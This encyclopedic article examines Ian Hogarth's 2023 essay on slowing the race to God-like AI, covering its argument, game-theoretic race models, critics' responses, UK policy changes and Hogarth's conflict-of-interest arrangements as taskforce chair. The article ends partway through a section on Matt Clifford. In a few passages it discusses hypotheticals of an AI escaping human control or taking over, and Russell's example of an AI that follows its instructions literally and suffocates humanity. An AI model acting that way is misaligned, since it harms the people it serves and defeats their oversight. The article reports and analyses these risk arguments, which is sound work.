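# Ian Hogarth's 2023 essay "We must slow down the race to God-like AI"

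## The essay and its argument

The *Financial Times* published "We must slow down the race to God-like AI", an essay by the British technology investor Ian Hogarth, on 12 April 2023. Hogarth argued that a few companies were hurrying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, without a safe way to build it or any public body overseeing them. The essay went viral, and two months later the British government put Hogarth in charge of a new AI safety taskforce, as TIME recounted in its profile *Ian Hogarth* (2023).

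Hogarth writes on his website that he earned a first-class degree in engineering at Cambridge, built a computer vision system in 2004 to classify images of cancer biopsies, and from 2014 invested in more than 50 start-ups that apply machine learning, including Anthropic. He had earlier co-founded Songkick, a concert-discovery service, and since 2018 he has co-written the *State of AI Report*, an annual survey of progress in the field. His tone was once more optimistic. Thornhill (2019), in *AI angel-investor Ian Hogarth*, recorded him predicting that "machine learning is going to eat software", though he already allowed that the technology could turn out very badly as well as very well. He later told TIME that his mood changed because he learned things from the founders he met about where the world was heading that "just weren't really visible in any public setting".

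By April 2023, OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT, in November 2022, and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March. Both are built on foundation models, which are large AI models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses. People in the field call the most capable ones frontier models. TIME put generative AI on its cover in February, and in March it ran an essay by the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky that reporters and officials discussed in the White House briefing room.

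The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March. Its signatories, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, described an "out-of-control race". They asked every laboratory to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Kahn (2023) reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that more than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March; by 5 May the count was 27,565. Hogarth's essay appeared three weeks after the letter's date and shared its diagnosis, but he wanted a different kind of remedy, with lasting changes in who builds these systems and who supervises the builders.

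### From premises to conclusion

Hogarth disliked the abbreviation AGI, which he thought too small for the thing. He wrote instead of "God-like AI", by which he meant a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world. Al-Sibai, in *Machine Learning Investor Warns AI Is Becoming Like a God*, gives the fullest press account of what he said about it. One can set out the argument like this:

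1. AGI may be near, and nobody can predict exactly when it will arrive.
2. A God-like AI could escape human control and make humanity obsolete or extinct.
3. Nobody yet knows how to build such a system safely.
4. A few private companies are racing to build one without democratic oversight.
5. Therefore companies and governments should slow the race.

Hogarth supported his first premise with a conversation. He had asked a machine learning researcher he knew how close AGI was, and the researcher had replied "from now onwards". Hogarth asked whether the researcher should be warning people. The researcher plainly felt the responsibility but seemed, like many colleagues, to be moving with the pace of the field. Hogarth thought of his four-year-old son, and his shock turned to anger that a small group of companies could make decisions affecting all life on Earth. The conversation is thin evidence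 for when AGI will arrive, since it gives one unnamed person's opinion. Hogarth acknowledged that the view was not universal and that other estimates ran from a decade to half a century or more.

The second premise has more support. Longreads, which recommended the essay, reproduced an example that Hogarth took from a 2021 lecture by Stuart Russell. The United Nations asks an AGI to make the oceans less acidic. Knowing that a careless instruction is dangerous, the officials specify that the by-products must be non-toxic and must not harm fish. The system devises a self-multiplying catalyst that meets every condition, but the reaction consumes a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere and everyone suffocates. The example illustrates the problem of alignment, the research field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It shows that a system could cause a disaster by following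 its instructions exactly. It does not show how likely this is, because it gives no reason to think that anyone would let a system release such a catalyst without first testing it in a tank.

Russell's case is an accident, which is one of several routes to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Omaar (2023) added deliberate misuse by a hostile state or terrorist group, and structural disruption, as when AI that can locate a rival's nuclear forces upsets deterrence. Omaar, a policy analyst who briefed a US Senate forum, was sceptical of Hogarth's vocabulary. Hogarth also acknowledged harms that already fall on particular groups of people, but his case for slowing down rests mainly on the catastrophe that could affect everyone.

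Hogarth's first two premises concern different kinds of machine. The dates he quoted are for AGI, a machine about as capable as a person, while the danger he described comes from a machine far more capable than any person. He connected the two by treating "God-like AI" as the accurate name for AGI, and by predicting that someone would eventually remove humans from the learning process and so create a system that improves itself without limit. That prediction may well be right, but he asserted it without arguing for it. Readers who expect a long interval between human-level and superhuman machines will find his argument less urgent.

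The third and fourth premises draw on Hogarth's own experience. He counted himself a member of the community he was criticising, and he admitted that he had wrestled with his small stake in Anthropic, a company he thought took alignment seriously but was still caught in the race. He resolved to put no more money into companies that contributed to the race, and to back start-ups working on safety or on narrowly useful AI. He also wrote about his younger sister, a doctor, who died of an incurable brain tumour in 2015. He had hoped desperately for the sort of medical breakthrough that enthusiasts promise from AGI, so he could acknowledge the strength of the case for speed before rejecting it.

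The conclusion depends on premises 2 and 3. If a God-like AI would stay under control, or if the companies already had a dependable method of alignment, nobody would need to fear its early arrival for this reason. Premise 1 matters less than its place at the start of the essay suggests, because even a modest chance of AGI within a decade is enough to worry about if the work on safety could take as long. Premise 4 supports a demand for oversight but gives no independent reason to slow down, because a parliament could supervise the race closely and vote to speed it up.

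The argument also depends on people using the extra time to make AI safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose racing in *Against racing to AGI*, but they acknowledge that researchers may need powerful systems both to learn how to align such systems and to use as assistants. To the extent that this is so, slowing the race also slows alignment research, and delay helps less than it seems to. Hogarth's call for companies to spend more on alignment is therefore part of his argument, because a delay would achieve little if nobody did that work.

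### Why a developer who fears the danger may still race

Some of the people running the laboratories say they would like to slow down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with a public exchange from January 2026, in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, faced the question of whether he would call for a pause if he could be sure that his rivals would all stop as well. He answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, and added that an enforceable agreement to slow down was very hard to get. In a race of this kind, each developer hurries because it expects its rivals to hurry.

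A small example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Laboratories A and B each choose whether to be careful or to hurry. Being first with a safe AGI is worth 100 to a laboratory, and coming second to a safe rival is worth 20. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one hurries, it is certain to be first. A company that cares only about its profits counts a disaster as zero, while one whose directors also care about everybody else counts it as a heavy loss, say 200.

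| Choices | Chance of disaster | Value to A if disaster counts as 0 | Value to A if disaster counts as −200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both take care | 5% | 57 | 47 |
| A hurries, B takes care | 20% | 80 | 40 |
| A takes care, B hurries | 20% | 16 | −24 |
| Both hurry | 30% | 42 | −18 |

The top figure in the third column is 95 per cent of 60, the average of 100 and 20, and the other figures are calculated the same way. If disaster counts as zero, A does better by hurrying whatever B does. A gets 80 rather than 57 if B takes care, and 42 rather than 16 if B hurries. The same is true for B. This is the prisoner's dilemma of game theory, in which both hurry and get 42 each, although they would get 57 each if both took care.

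In the last column, A does better to take care if B does so (47 against 40), but still does better to hurry if B hurries (−18 against −24). A therefore does better to take care only if it puts the chance that B will do so above 6 in 13, or about 46 per cent. Two boards of directors that are sincerely frightened of disaster will still race if each distrusts the other enough. Care becomes the better choice regardless of what the rival does only when a disaster counts as a loss of more than 260.

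Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find much the same progression in a model of two states: as the perceived harm from losing control rises, a race can become a problem of trust and then a pause that suits both sides. They also find that when one side is well ahead, a case the symmetrical example leaves out, the leader may prefer to pause while the laggard keeps racing, seeing its only chance to overtake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first nation to build AGI could dominate all the others, so they lower the value of racing alone to equal that of mutual restraint. With their numbers, a state still loses nothing by racing, whatever its rival does, so their case depends mainly on another claim, that a state which holds back makes its rivals less likely to race.

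### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

Real developers choose among many degrees of caution. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published ten years before Hogarth's essay, models this choice. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins the race. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 finds a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

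Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. On the other side of the ledger, the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. Teams stop trimming when gain and loss balance, that is, when *se*/µ = 1/*n*. This gives

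*s* = µ/(*en*),

with complete safety wherever the formula exceeds 1. Two wholly hostile teams with µ = 1 therefore settle at *s* = 1/2, an even chance of disaster. With five such teams the chance is 80 per cent. Halve the enmity between the two teams and it drops to zero.

Enmity (*e*) here measures how bad a team considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster, so a team that dreads disaster more has a lower *e*. The frightened laboratory in the table, which counts disaster as −200, has an *e* of 80/300, or about 0.27. That is low enough for complete safety when µ = 1. But when µ is 0.2, which means that cutting corners adds a great deal of speed compared with skill, two such laboratories settle at *s* = 0.375, and a disaster is more likely than not despite their sincere fear of it.

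The model is simple because it rests on strong assumptions. The first AI determines the whole outcome, every precaution slows a team down, all teams are equally hostile to one another, and there is no government. Each team also chooses once and cannot change its choice after seeing what the others do. This last assumption matters most for a finding that surprised Armstrong and colleagues, that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. If the two hostile teams with µ = 1 learn each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds, because a leader with a close rival has to drop precautions to stay ahead.

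Models in which firms can observe and respond to one another suggest the opposite. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh show that if each firm sees immediately when its rival stops, and each knows the other to be rational, competition pushes the technology only to a definite limit, provided the danger eventually outweighs the profit from continuing. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, an endless race can sustain itself, and disaster is then certain. Their 2026 paper *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest capabilities until they deploy them, since a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before anyone responds. The opposing results are compatible, because learning that a rival is close behind tempts a team to cut corners, whereas learning that the rival has slowed down makes it safe to slow down too. Even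 quick detection of a rival's slowdown can backfire when trust is moderate, because each firm then loses little by waiting for the other to stop first.

### The proposals

According to Longreads' summary, Hogarth asked companies to spend more on alignment research, cooperate instead of competing, and accept government oversight. He wanted the leading laboratories to coordinate closely or even merge. He urged legislators to question laboratory heads under oath, with independent experts there to cross-examine them. Legislators would ask when the heads expected God-like AI, what security problems they had found in their models and why they were confident of achieving alignment. Ultimately he favoured turning the companies into something like CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund and govern jointly.

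The race model helps to show what each of these could do. Alignment research that reduces how much safety slows a team down works like a rise in µ. An increase from 1 to 1.5 cuts the danger in a race between two hostile teams from 50 per cent to 25. Mergers reduce *n*, and joint projects reduce *e* as well, which is why Armstrong and colleagues recommended both. A CERN for AI is the limiting case, a single project with no rivals. It works only if every serious competitor joins, since one determined outsider is enough to restart the race.

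Rivals can lower the stakes without merging. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the same model to companies that promise to give away part of any enormous profit. If two wholly hostile companies each pledge half the prize to causes that both value as highly as their own gain, the loser still gets half of what it wanted. Their effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, which is enough for complete safety when µ = 1. But rivals may not believe the pledge, because the winner of such a race might be powerful enough to ignore a court.

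Oversight changes the payoffs directly. In the two-laboratory example, a penalty of 27 for haste would make care the better choice for a company that thinks only of profit, whatever its rival did. A regulator could impose the penalty only on companies within its jurisdiction, and only if it could tell haste from care, which sworn testimony would help it do. Hogarth thought the race would continue, and that it would probably take "a major misuse event" to rouse governments and the public.

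## How readers and critics responded

Hogarth's essay appeared online on a Wednesday and in print in the *Financial Times* weekend edition of 15–16 April 2023. Most public responses from readers were short and approving. Longreads recommended it on 14 April as "insightful — but also terrifying". Al-Sibai, writing for the technology news site Futurism, opened with "Be Afraid" and retold the argument largely in Hogarth's own sentences, without quoting anyone who disagreed. In a piece with the same title as the essay, the Indian investment firm Marcellus urged its readers to finish the essay despite its length.

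People who already worried about AI welcomed the essay. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to work out how to do the most good, a post with the same title said that Hogarth "got a lot of things right". Only a few people commented. One of them pointed out that Hogarth was not a *Financial Times* journalist, and said she had linked to the essay in the movement's April newsletter. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #8* (2023), part of his weekly round-up of AI news, that the fear of AI killing everyone had made the front page of the *Financial Times*.

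TIME called the essay "viral" but gave no figures for its readership. These reactions show that investors, technology reporters and people concerned with AI safety read it. They are poor evidence that it persuaded anyone, because none of these readers reported changing their minds.

### Objections and replies

Few critics seem to have addressed the essay in detail. One exception is *Artificial Intelligence*, by the little-known blogger kai1527427, who wrote his notes about a month after the essay was published and posted them two years later. The better-known critics were responding to the pause letter or to talk of superintelligence in general, so their objections apply to Hogarth only where he held the same views.

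The most common complaint was that fear of future machines distracts people from the harm that existing ones do. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had made it on 31 March, twelve days before the essay appeared. They were responding to the pause letter, which cited "Stochastic Parrots", their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they wrote that the harms of AI "are real and present" and come from the people and corporations that deploy it. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions.

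They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish real media from synthetic, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). In a sharper passage relayed by Axbom (2023), they said they were not surprised to see such a letter from a "longtermist" organisation, one that gives great weight to the distant future, but were dismayed by the computing professionals who had joined it. Mitchell told reporters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have" (Reuters, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

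Hogarth knew of this objection when he wrote. According to kai1527427, he cited Gebru for the view that governments should regulate misuse directly, and he acknowledged the harms AI was already causing. He and the four researchers therefore disagreed about priorities more than about facts. But a brief acknowledgement did not answer the critics' fear that talk of catastrophe would use up the limited time of ministers and legislators.

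James O'Sullivan, who lectures on technology and culture at University College Cork, made a much fuller version of the complaint in December 2025. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* contrasts the imagined catastrophe with the conditions of warehouse workers whose handheld devices track their bathroom breaks, and of moderators who view child abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter it. O'Sullivan criticises governments in general and names the British Taskforce, though not Hogarth, as a body whose mandate "centers on extreme, hypothetical risks". Hogarth had told TIME in 2023 that the Taskforce would put near-term risks first, and gave cyberattacks and dangerous pathogens as examples. Both descriptions have some merit, since AI-assisted hacking is a near-term risk but safety research on it does nothing for the warehouse workers.

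It is harder to establish whether one concern crowds out the other. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that in 2023 existential risk often "eclipsed" the material harms of corporate AI in policy fights. O'Sullivan offers legislation as evidence, but his examples are mixed. The European Union's AI Act regulates present harms and also has a section on the risks of the largest models. President Biden's executive order mentioned civil rights, labour and discrimination, but placed its firmest duties on developers of very capable systems. O'Sullivan makes a reasonable case that official attention tilted towards future systems, but he does not show that any government would have passed stronger labour or surveillance rules if nobody had mentioned extinction.

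AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns mainly on present harms, accepts in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that long-term risks also deserve serious attention. It rejects AGI as the sole focus, though Hogarth never asked for that. It also objects that longtermists and effective altruists receive outsized resources, an objection that a single essay can hardly answer.

### The name, and whom it serves

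The phrase "God-like AI" suggested to kai1527427 that Hogarth wanted an emotional debate instead of a rational one. He predicted that it would shut sincerely religious people out of the discussion and encourage a witch-hunt among the superstitious. He also complained that Hogarth treated AGI as inevitable, although more than a few experts still doubted that anyone could build it. Progress in AI since 2023 has considerably weakened this last complaint.

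Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to calling AI "superhuman", a term close to Hogarth's "God-like". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) describes challenging Yoshua Bengio at a conference in September 2023. She asked him how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence becomes superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". She thinks such language leads people to undervalue what is human in themselves. But she agrees with Bengio that unpredictable AI in critical infrastructure and defence is dangerous and that governments urgently need to control it better.

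Hogarth defined God-like AI by its abilities, and his definition doesn't require feeling or conscience. In Stuart Russell's example of the oceans, a system skilled at chemistry could suffocate everyone without feeling anything. Vallor's argument therefore doesn't reduce the danger, but it does count against the name, since believers usually credit a god with wisdom and moral authority as well as power. Mowshowitz argues that AIs could take control of the future if they were "merely more powerful" than people, rather than far more powerful. If he is right, "God-like" also sets the threshold too high, and readers who wait for something divine may stay unconcerned for too long.

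A more political criticism is that frightening language helps the companies it seems to accuse. According to Kahn's report in Fortune, Emily Bender said when the pause letter came out that it fed the hype around AI even as it claimed to point out the dangers. O'Sullivan treats such language as a business strategy, arguing that executives who warn of extinction present themselves as indispensable guardians, and that investors stop asking when a company will turn a profit if they believe it is making humanity's last invention.

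This may well explain some executives' speeches. It explains Hogarth's essay less well, because few companies would pay for a campaign to question their leaders under oath and turn the companies into a public laboratory. O'Sullivan's own remedies are surprisingly close to Hogarth's. He suggests that developers might have to prove safety before deployment, the public might own key computing resources, and international agreements might limit the most dangerous research. Both men resent that a small group of technologists should decide everybody's future. They disagree about whether extinction is a serious possibility, and therefore about why democratic control is needed. Investors could still read the essay as an advertisement, whatever Hogarth intended.

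kai1527427 asked who would benefit from blaming the machine. In the ocean example, he argued, whoever connects the AI to the chemical plant is responsible for what follows, and talk of God-like powers gives that person an excuse. This is a good argument for clear legal liability, which Hogarth did not oppose. It works less well as an objection to prevention. Courts deter people who expect to be caught and punished, and after a true extinction there would be no court.

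### An investor's warning

The blogger kai1527427 pointed out that Hogarth had a financial interest in the industry he was criticising, and predicted that advocates of regulation would be among those to benefit from it. In *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023), the campaign group The Citizens traced similar connections for Matt Clifford, an investor who helped to organise the British summit and whose company had received money from two founders of DeepMind.

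Hogarth disclosed his Anthropic shares in the essay and noted in the company's favour that 42 per cent of its team had worked on alignment in 2021. Readers can therefore allow for bias, but they can't determine its size or direction from the disclosure alone. Converting Anthropic into a body like CERN would probably have cost him money. Milder regulation could have helped him, because licences and tests that a large laboratory can afford may keep out smaller competitors. Strict safety rules would also bring customers to the safety start-ups he planned to keep backing.

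Hogarth's interests therefore favor different conclusions, and they don't determine whether his premises are true. Although he is a shareholder, other people can check his claim that the laboratories lack a safe method. His interests matter more when readers have to take his word, as when he reports an unnamed researcher's opinion about when AGI would arrive.

### Rivals who do not slow down

Critics of the pause letter objected, in several forms, that careless developers may overtake careful ones that slow down. Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, observed that a halt to anything more powerful than GPT-4 would hold OpenAI where it was while its competitors, some of which employed signatories of the letter, caught up. A critic quoted in Kahn's report saw no realistic way to enforce a moratorium without governments, and called it "anti-competitive" for governments to pause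 technologies they do not understand. In *AI overregulation risks human progress*, Matthew Lesh of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, argued on commercial grounds that "fear mongering risks setting fire to a nascent industry". He was answering the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, who had said that humans could lose control of superintelligent AI.

Spinellis's version of the objection does not apply to Hogarth's programme, because hearings and mergers do not halt the leader while others advance. Hogarth reminded OpenAI that its charter expresses a willingness to "merge and assist", and said the time to do so had come. But supervision that slows Western laboratories could still help foreign ones. Hogarth's answer on China, as the blogger kai1527427 reports it, was that the Communist Party would be unlikely to allow AGI because the machine could "become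 more powerful than Xi Jinping". The blogger called this a sad anticlimax. The answer is weak because it rests on a guess about one leadership's fears, and a government that fears AGI might still hurry to build everything just short of it.

Western governments can slow the race largely by themselves if the guess is right, but otherwise they need an agreement with Beijing, as the models of the race also suggest. The objection also has a weakness, which O'Sullivan identifies while rejecting most of Hogarth's vocabulary. Every company can justify its speed by pointing to a competitor that might be less careful, so that "Speed becomes safety, and caution becomes recklessness," but the companies cannot all be more careful than their competitors.

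### Did the essay change the British debate?

Discussion of existential risk from AI had reached Britain's elite press before Hogarth's essay. Russell had told his story about the oceans in the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021. Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?* (2023), a hostile account, recalls an MP asking about runaway AI at a parliamentary hearing. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), dated 22 February, records a session that fits that description, with witnesses from Google, BT and Microsoft. People inside government had been worried even earlier. Phillips (2023) had been recruited to Downing Street by Dominic Cummings, who was Boris Johnson's chief adviser until late 2020. He wrote in *The Spectator* that researchers had told his team they were much closer to superintelligence than the public knew.

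The more interesting possibility is that the essay helped to change official policy during the spring of 2023, when a good deal happened quickly.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute dates its pause letter |
| 29 March | A British white paper proposes light-touch regulation of AI |
| 12 April | The *Financial Times* publishes Hogarth's essay |
| 1 May | News breaks that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI |
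| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement on extinction |
| 7 June | Sunak announces a global summit on AI safety |
| 12 June | Sunak speaks in London of developing "safe AI" |
| 18 June | The government names Hogarth as chair of its Taskforce |

In under three months, the government moved from favouring light-touch regulation to planning a summit on catastrophic risks, and the essay appeared early in that period. After the meeting of 24 May, the government announced that Sunak and the chief executives had discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". A forum post, *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*, reproduced the announcement, and a commenter objected that the wording did not show that Sunak himself had used the phrase.

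TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives more detail, citing two people with knowledge of the meeting. They said Sunak surprised the laboratory heads by turning from economic opportunities to risks, and asked why they had signed a declaration that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety did not publish its statement making that comparison until six days after the meeting. Sunak may have heard of it in advance, since the organisers had to collect signatures first, or TIME's two sources may have merged separate memories. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Hinton.

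Writers gave several explanations for the government's change of tone. Hayward (2023), in *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?*, cited apocalyptic warnings from scientists and panic about ChatGPT. Sanchez Graells thought recent claims about an existential threat had "jolted" Sunak into action. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) connected the summit announcement with the extinction statement, while the New Statesman (2026) reported that Hassabis had briefed Sunak on the subject in 2023. Spiked blamed billionaires who had spent a decade buying respectability for fringe ideas. TIME did mention the essay, alongside Hogarth's appointment, but did not say that one led to the other.

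Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records that several peers invoked Hinton in the House of Lords on 24 July, and that one said nobody should lightly dismiss existential risk as scaremongering. It also records that another peer named Hogarth's appointment as a cause for hope, alongside the voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained from technology companies. Chace, in *The Bletchley Park summit on AI safety*, credits the summit with breaking the taboo among national leaders on discussing existential risk, although Downing Street had already used the phrase "existential threats" in writing in May.

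The order of events is not enough to separate the essay's effect from these other influences. ChatGPT and GPT-4 alarmed Hogarth, Hinton and ministers at about the same time, so they could have prompted both the essay and the change of policy. Suppose, with invented figures, that the government had a 90 per cent chance of changing course that spring without the essay's influence and a 95 per cent chance with it. Someone who initially gave a 50 per cent chance that the essay mattered should raise that to only about 51 per cent after learning that the government changed course. Better evidence would be a minister's recollection, an official's email or a briefing paper that drew on Hogarth's argument. Use of his phrase "God-like AI" is an unreliable sign of the essay's influence, because writers on AI safety were already calling imagined systems "godlike" in 2022.

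The essay's effect on Hogarth's reputation is easier to see. When the government announced his appointment, another forum post, *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*, introduced him as the man who had written the *Financial Times* article and inferred that he took existential risk seriously. It also passed on his call for AI specialists and safety researchers to work with him. This is only one post, but it addressed the people he needed to hire, and the essay served as a credential with them.

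## The appointment to chair the government's taskforce

Before Hogarth published his essay, the government had already planned the taskforce he would chair. Ministers first mentioned a taskforce on foundation models in March 2023, in a review of foreign and defence policy, and set out its purpose on 24 April, twelve days after the essay appeared. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* describes a body modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit that secured Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. It would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and spend its £100 million on infrastructure and on AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers promised to make the technology safe, partly because businesses and the public would not adopt systems they did not trust. But they focused mostly on economic growth, and cited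 research suggesting that wide adoption could triple national productivity growth.

By 18 June, when ministers named Hogarth as chair, the emphasis had shifted to safety. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* put safety research first, and the Taskforce was to pursue it in time for the global summit that Sunak had announced eleven days earlier. Hogarth later described the £100 million to TIME as the largest investment by any state in AI safety, though ministers had first promised the same money largely for adoption.

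The government gave conventional reasons for choosing him: the *State of AI Report*, a visiting professorship at University College London, his record as a founder of Songkick and the venture capital firm Plural, and his "connections across the AI sector". It did not mention the essay. Sunak asked him to take the job, according to Kornaraki's *Πούλησε τις μετοχές της Anthropic και έχασε τουλάχιστον 10 εκατ. δολάρια* (2026). It is less clear who first proposed him. Matt Clifford was well placed to do so. TIME's profile of Clifford credits him with helping to design the Taskforce that spring, and he was advising Sunak on it until a chair could be found. Henry de Zoete, who also advised Sunak on AI, may have had a say too. The announcement does not credit either man with the choice.

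None of these accounts gives the essay as a reason for the appointment. That omission is only weak evidence that it played no part, because a government committed to light-touch regulation had little reason to advertise an essay that proposed turning AI companies into something like a public laboratory. The dates rule out the possibility that the essay led to the Taskforce's creation. But ministers could still have learned from it, less than two weeks before they said they were looking for a chair, that an investor with the right connections also took the risk of extinction seriously.

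### What he sold and what he kept

The connections that made Hogarth a strong candidate also gave him conflicts of interest. A chair could raise a company's value by praising it, buying from it or testing it leniently. Hogarth therefore agreed terms with Sarah Munby, the permanent secretary (the most senior civil servant) of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which housed the Taskforce. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, a public register the department updated in February 2025, gives the fullest account of those terms.

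Four of his investments fell directly within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic; Conjecture, a London company working on alignment; Lakera, which sells security for AI applications; and Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. He sold his shares in the first three. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company whose chief executive had publicly welcomed the Taskforce's funding in April, although the department considered Faculty out of scope. He made a separate arrangement for Stability AI, under which he would receive no personal gain from his shares, but the register gives no details of how it worked.

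Hogarth also promised to recuse himself whenever the Taskforce considered buying from a company in which he had a stake, and agreed not to share non-public information from his role with outside interests.

Shares in private companies can take months to sell, and their value may change a great deal in the meantime. The agreement therefore fixed the price of the shares Hogarth sold at its level in June 2023, when he became chair. Suppose a chair owns 1,000 shares worth £100 each on the day of the appointment and completes the sale nine months later, when they are worth £300 each. In an ordinary sale the chair would receive £300,000, and might have profited from speaking favourably about the company while in the post. At the fixed price the chair receives £100,000 however high the shares rise, so the financial incentive to praise the company ends on the day of the appointment.

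The other £200,000 goes to the buyer, which could create a new conflict if the buyer were a friend or business partner of the chair. The register does not name the buyers. The rule also works less well when a price falls, because someone then has to pay more than the shares are worth.

Hogarth said that selling his Anthropic shares cost him at least $10 million, Kornaraki reported in November 2026. Anthropic had just listed on the stock market at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, although its shares fell below the offer price within a week (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*). Nobody could have known the figure in 2023, but it suggests how large a conflict of interest the sale removed. Had he kept the shares, Hogarth would have chaired a body that tested Anthropic's models while owning part of the company during its rise.

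Hogarth sold his own shares but remained a general partner at Plural. He agreed to recuse himself when it bought or sold stakes in companies directly within the Taskforce's scope, but he could still own a small, passive share of a fund that held such companies. In a hypothetical case, if he owned 2 per cent of a fund whose stake in a laboratory rose by £5 million, the value of his share would rise by £100,000.

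The ban on sharing information could keep what Hogarth learned from his partners, but couldn't stop it from affecting his own judgement. Someone who sees what unreleased models can do may learn which start-ups those models will make obsolete, and can't forget it when a founder asks for money. Nobody could easily check whether such knowledge had influenced Hogarth's decisions.

### Questions from the House of Lords

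Parliament did not have these details when Hogarth gave evidence on 12 September 2023. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) shows that its chair, Baroness Stowell of Beeston, was sympathetic. She thought a conflict of interest was inevitable when someone came from industry into such a role, and asked how he was managing his, "particularly the business that is still investing" in start-ups. Hogarth talked about his shares and did not address Plural. He said that he and Munby had gone through every investment he had made, and that there was "some definite lunacy, in some ways, in taking an unpaid job" and then giving up valuable holdings.

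Stowell suggested that the department publish the steps it had taken, to protect Hogarth as much as anyone else. Hogarth welcomed scrutiny but said the unfinished sales were a reason to wait. Stowell wrote to the department on 22 September, and Munby (2023) replied on 19 October. Munby and Hogarth had signed a joint statement setting out the measures, but Munby would not publish it because she considered it commercially sensitive. She assured the committee that the department's normal policy applied, that she had reviewed his direct and indirect holdings in detail, and that regular checks would follow as the Taskforce's work changed. She did not name any companies in the letter or mention the fixed price or Plural, but she offered to meet Stowell to discuss the matter.

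This secrecy had some justification, because buyers may offer less if they know that an owner has to sell. That risk is smaller when the parties have already agreed how to calculate the price. The letter also appeared to conflict with the government's statement in June that the measures would take effect from the start of Hogarth's role, because in October Munby was still "putting in place" measures for each holding. The fixed price reconciles the two statements, since selling in winter at the June price leaves a person in much the same position as selling in June, but the committee could not have worked this out from the letter. Munby could have answered much of Stowell's question by publishing only the pricing rule, without revealing any company's business.

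### Matt Clifford's resignation from ARIA

Officials relied on recusal again in 2026, but the arrangement ended less than a week after it became public. Clifford had chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science, since it was founded. On 31 July officials learned that he intended to take a job at Anthropic. McDonald (2026), the science minister, later told Parliament that officials had assessed the conflict and agreed in August that he could keep both positions if he recused himself from decisions that might benefit Anthropic and protected ARIA's information.

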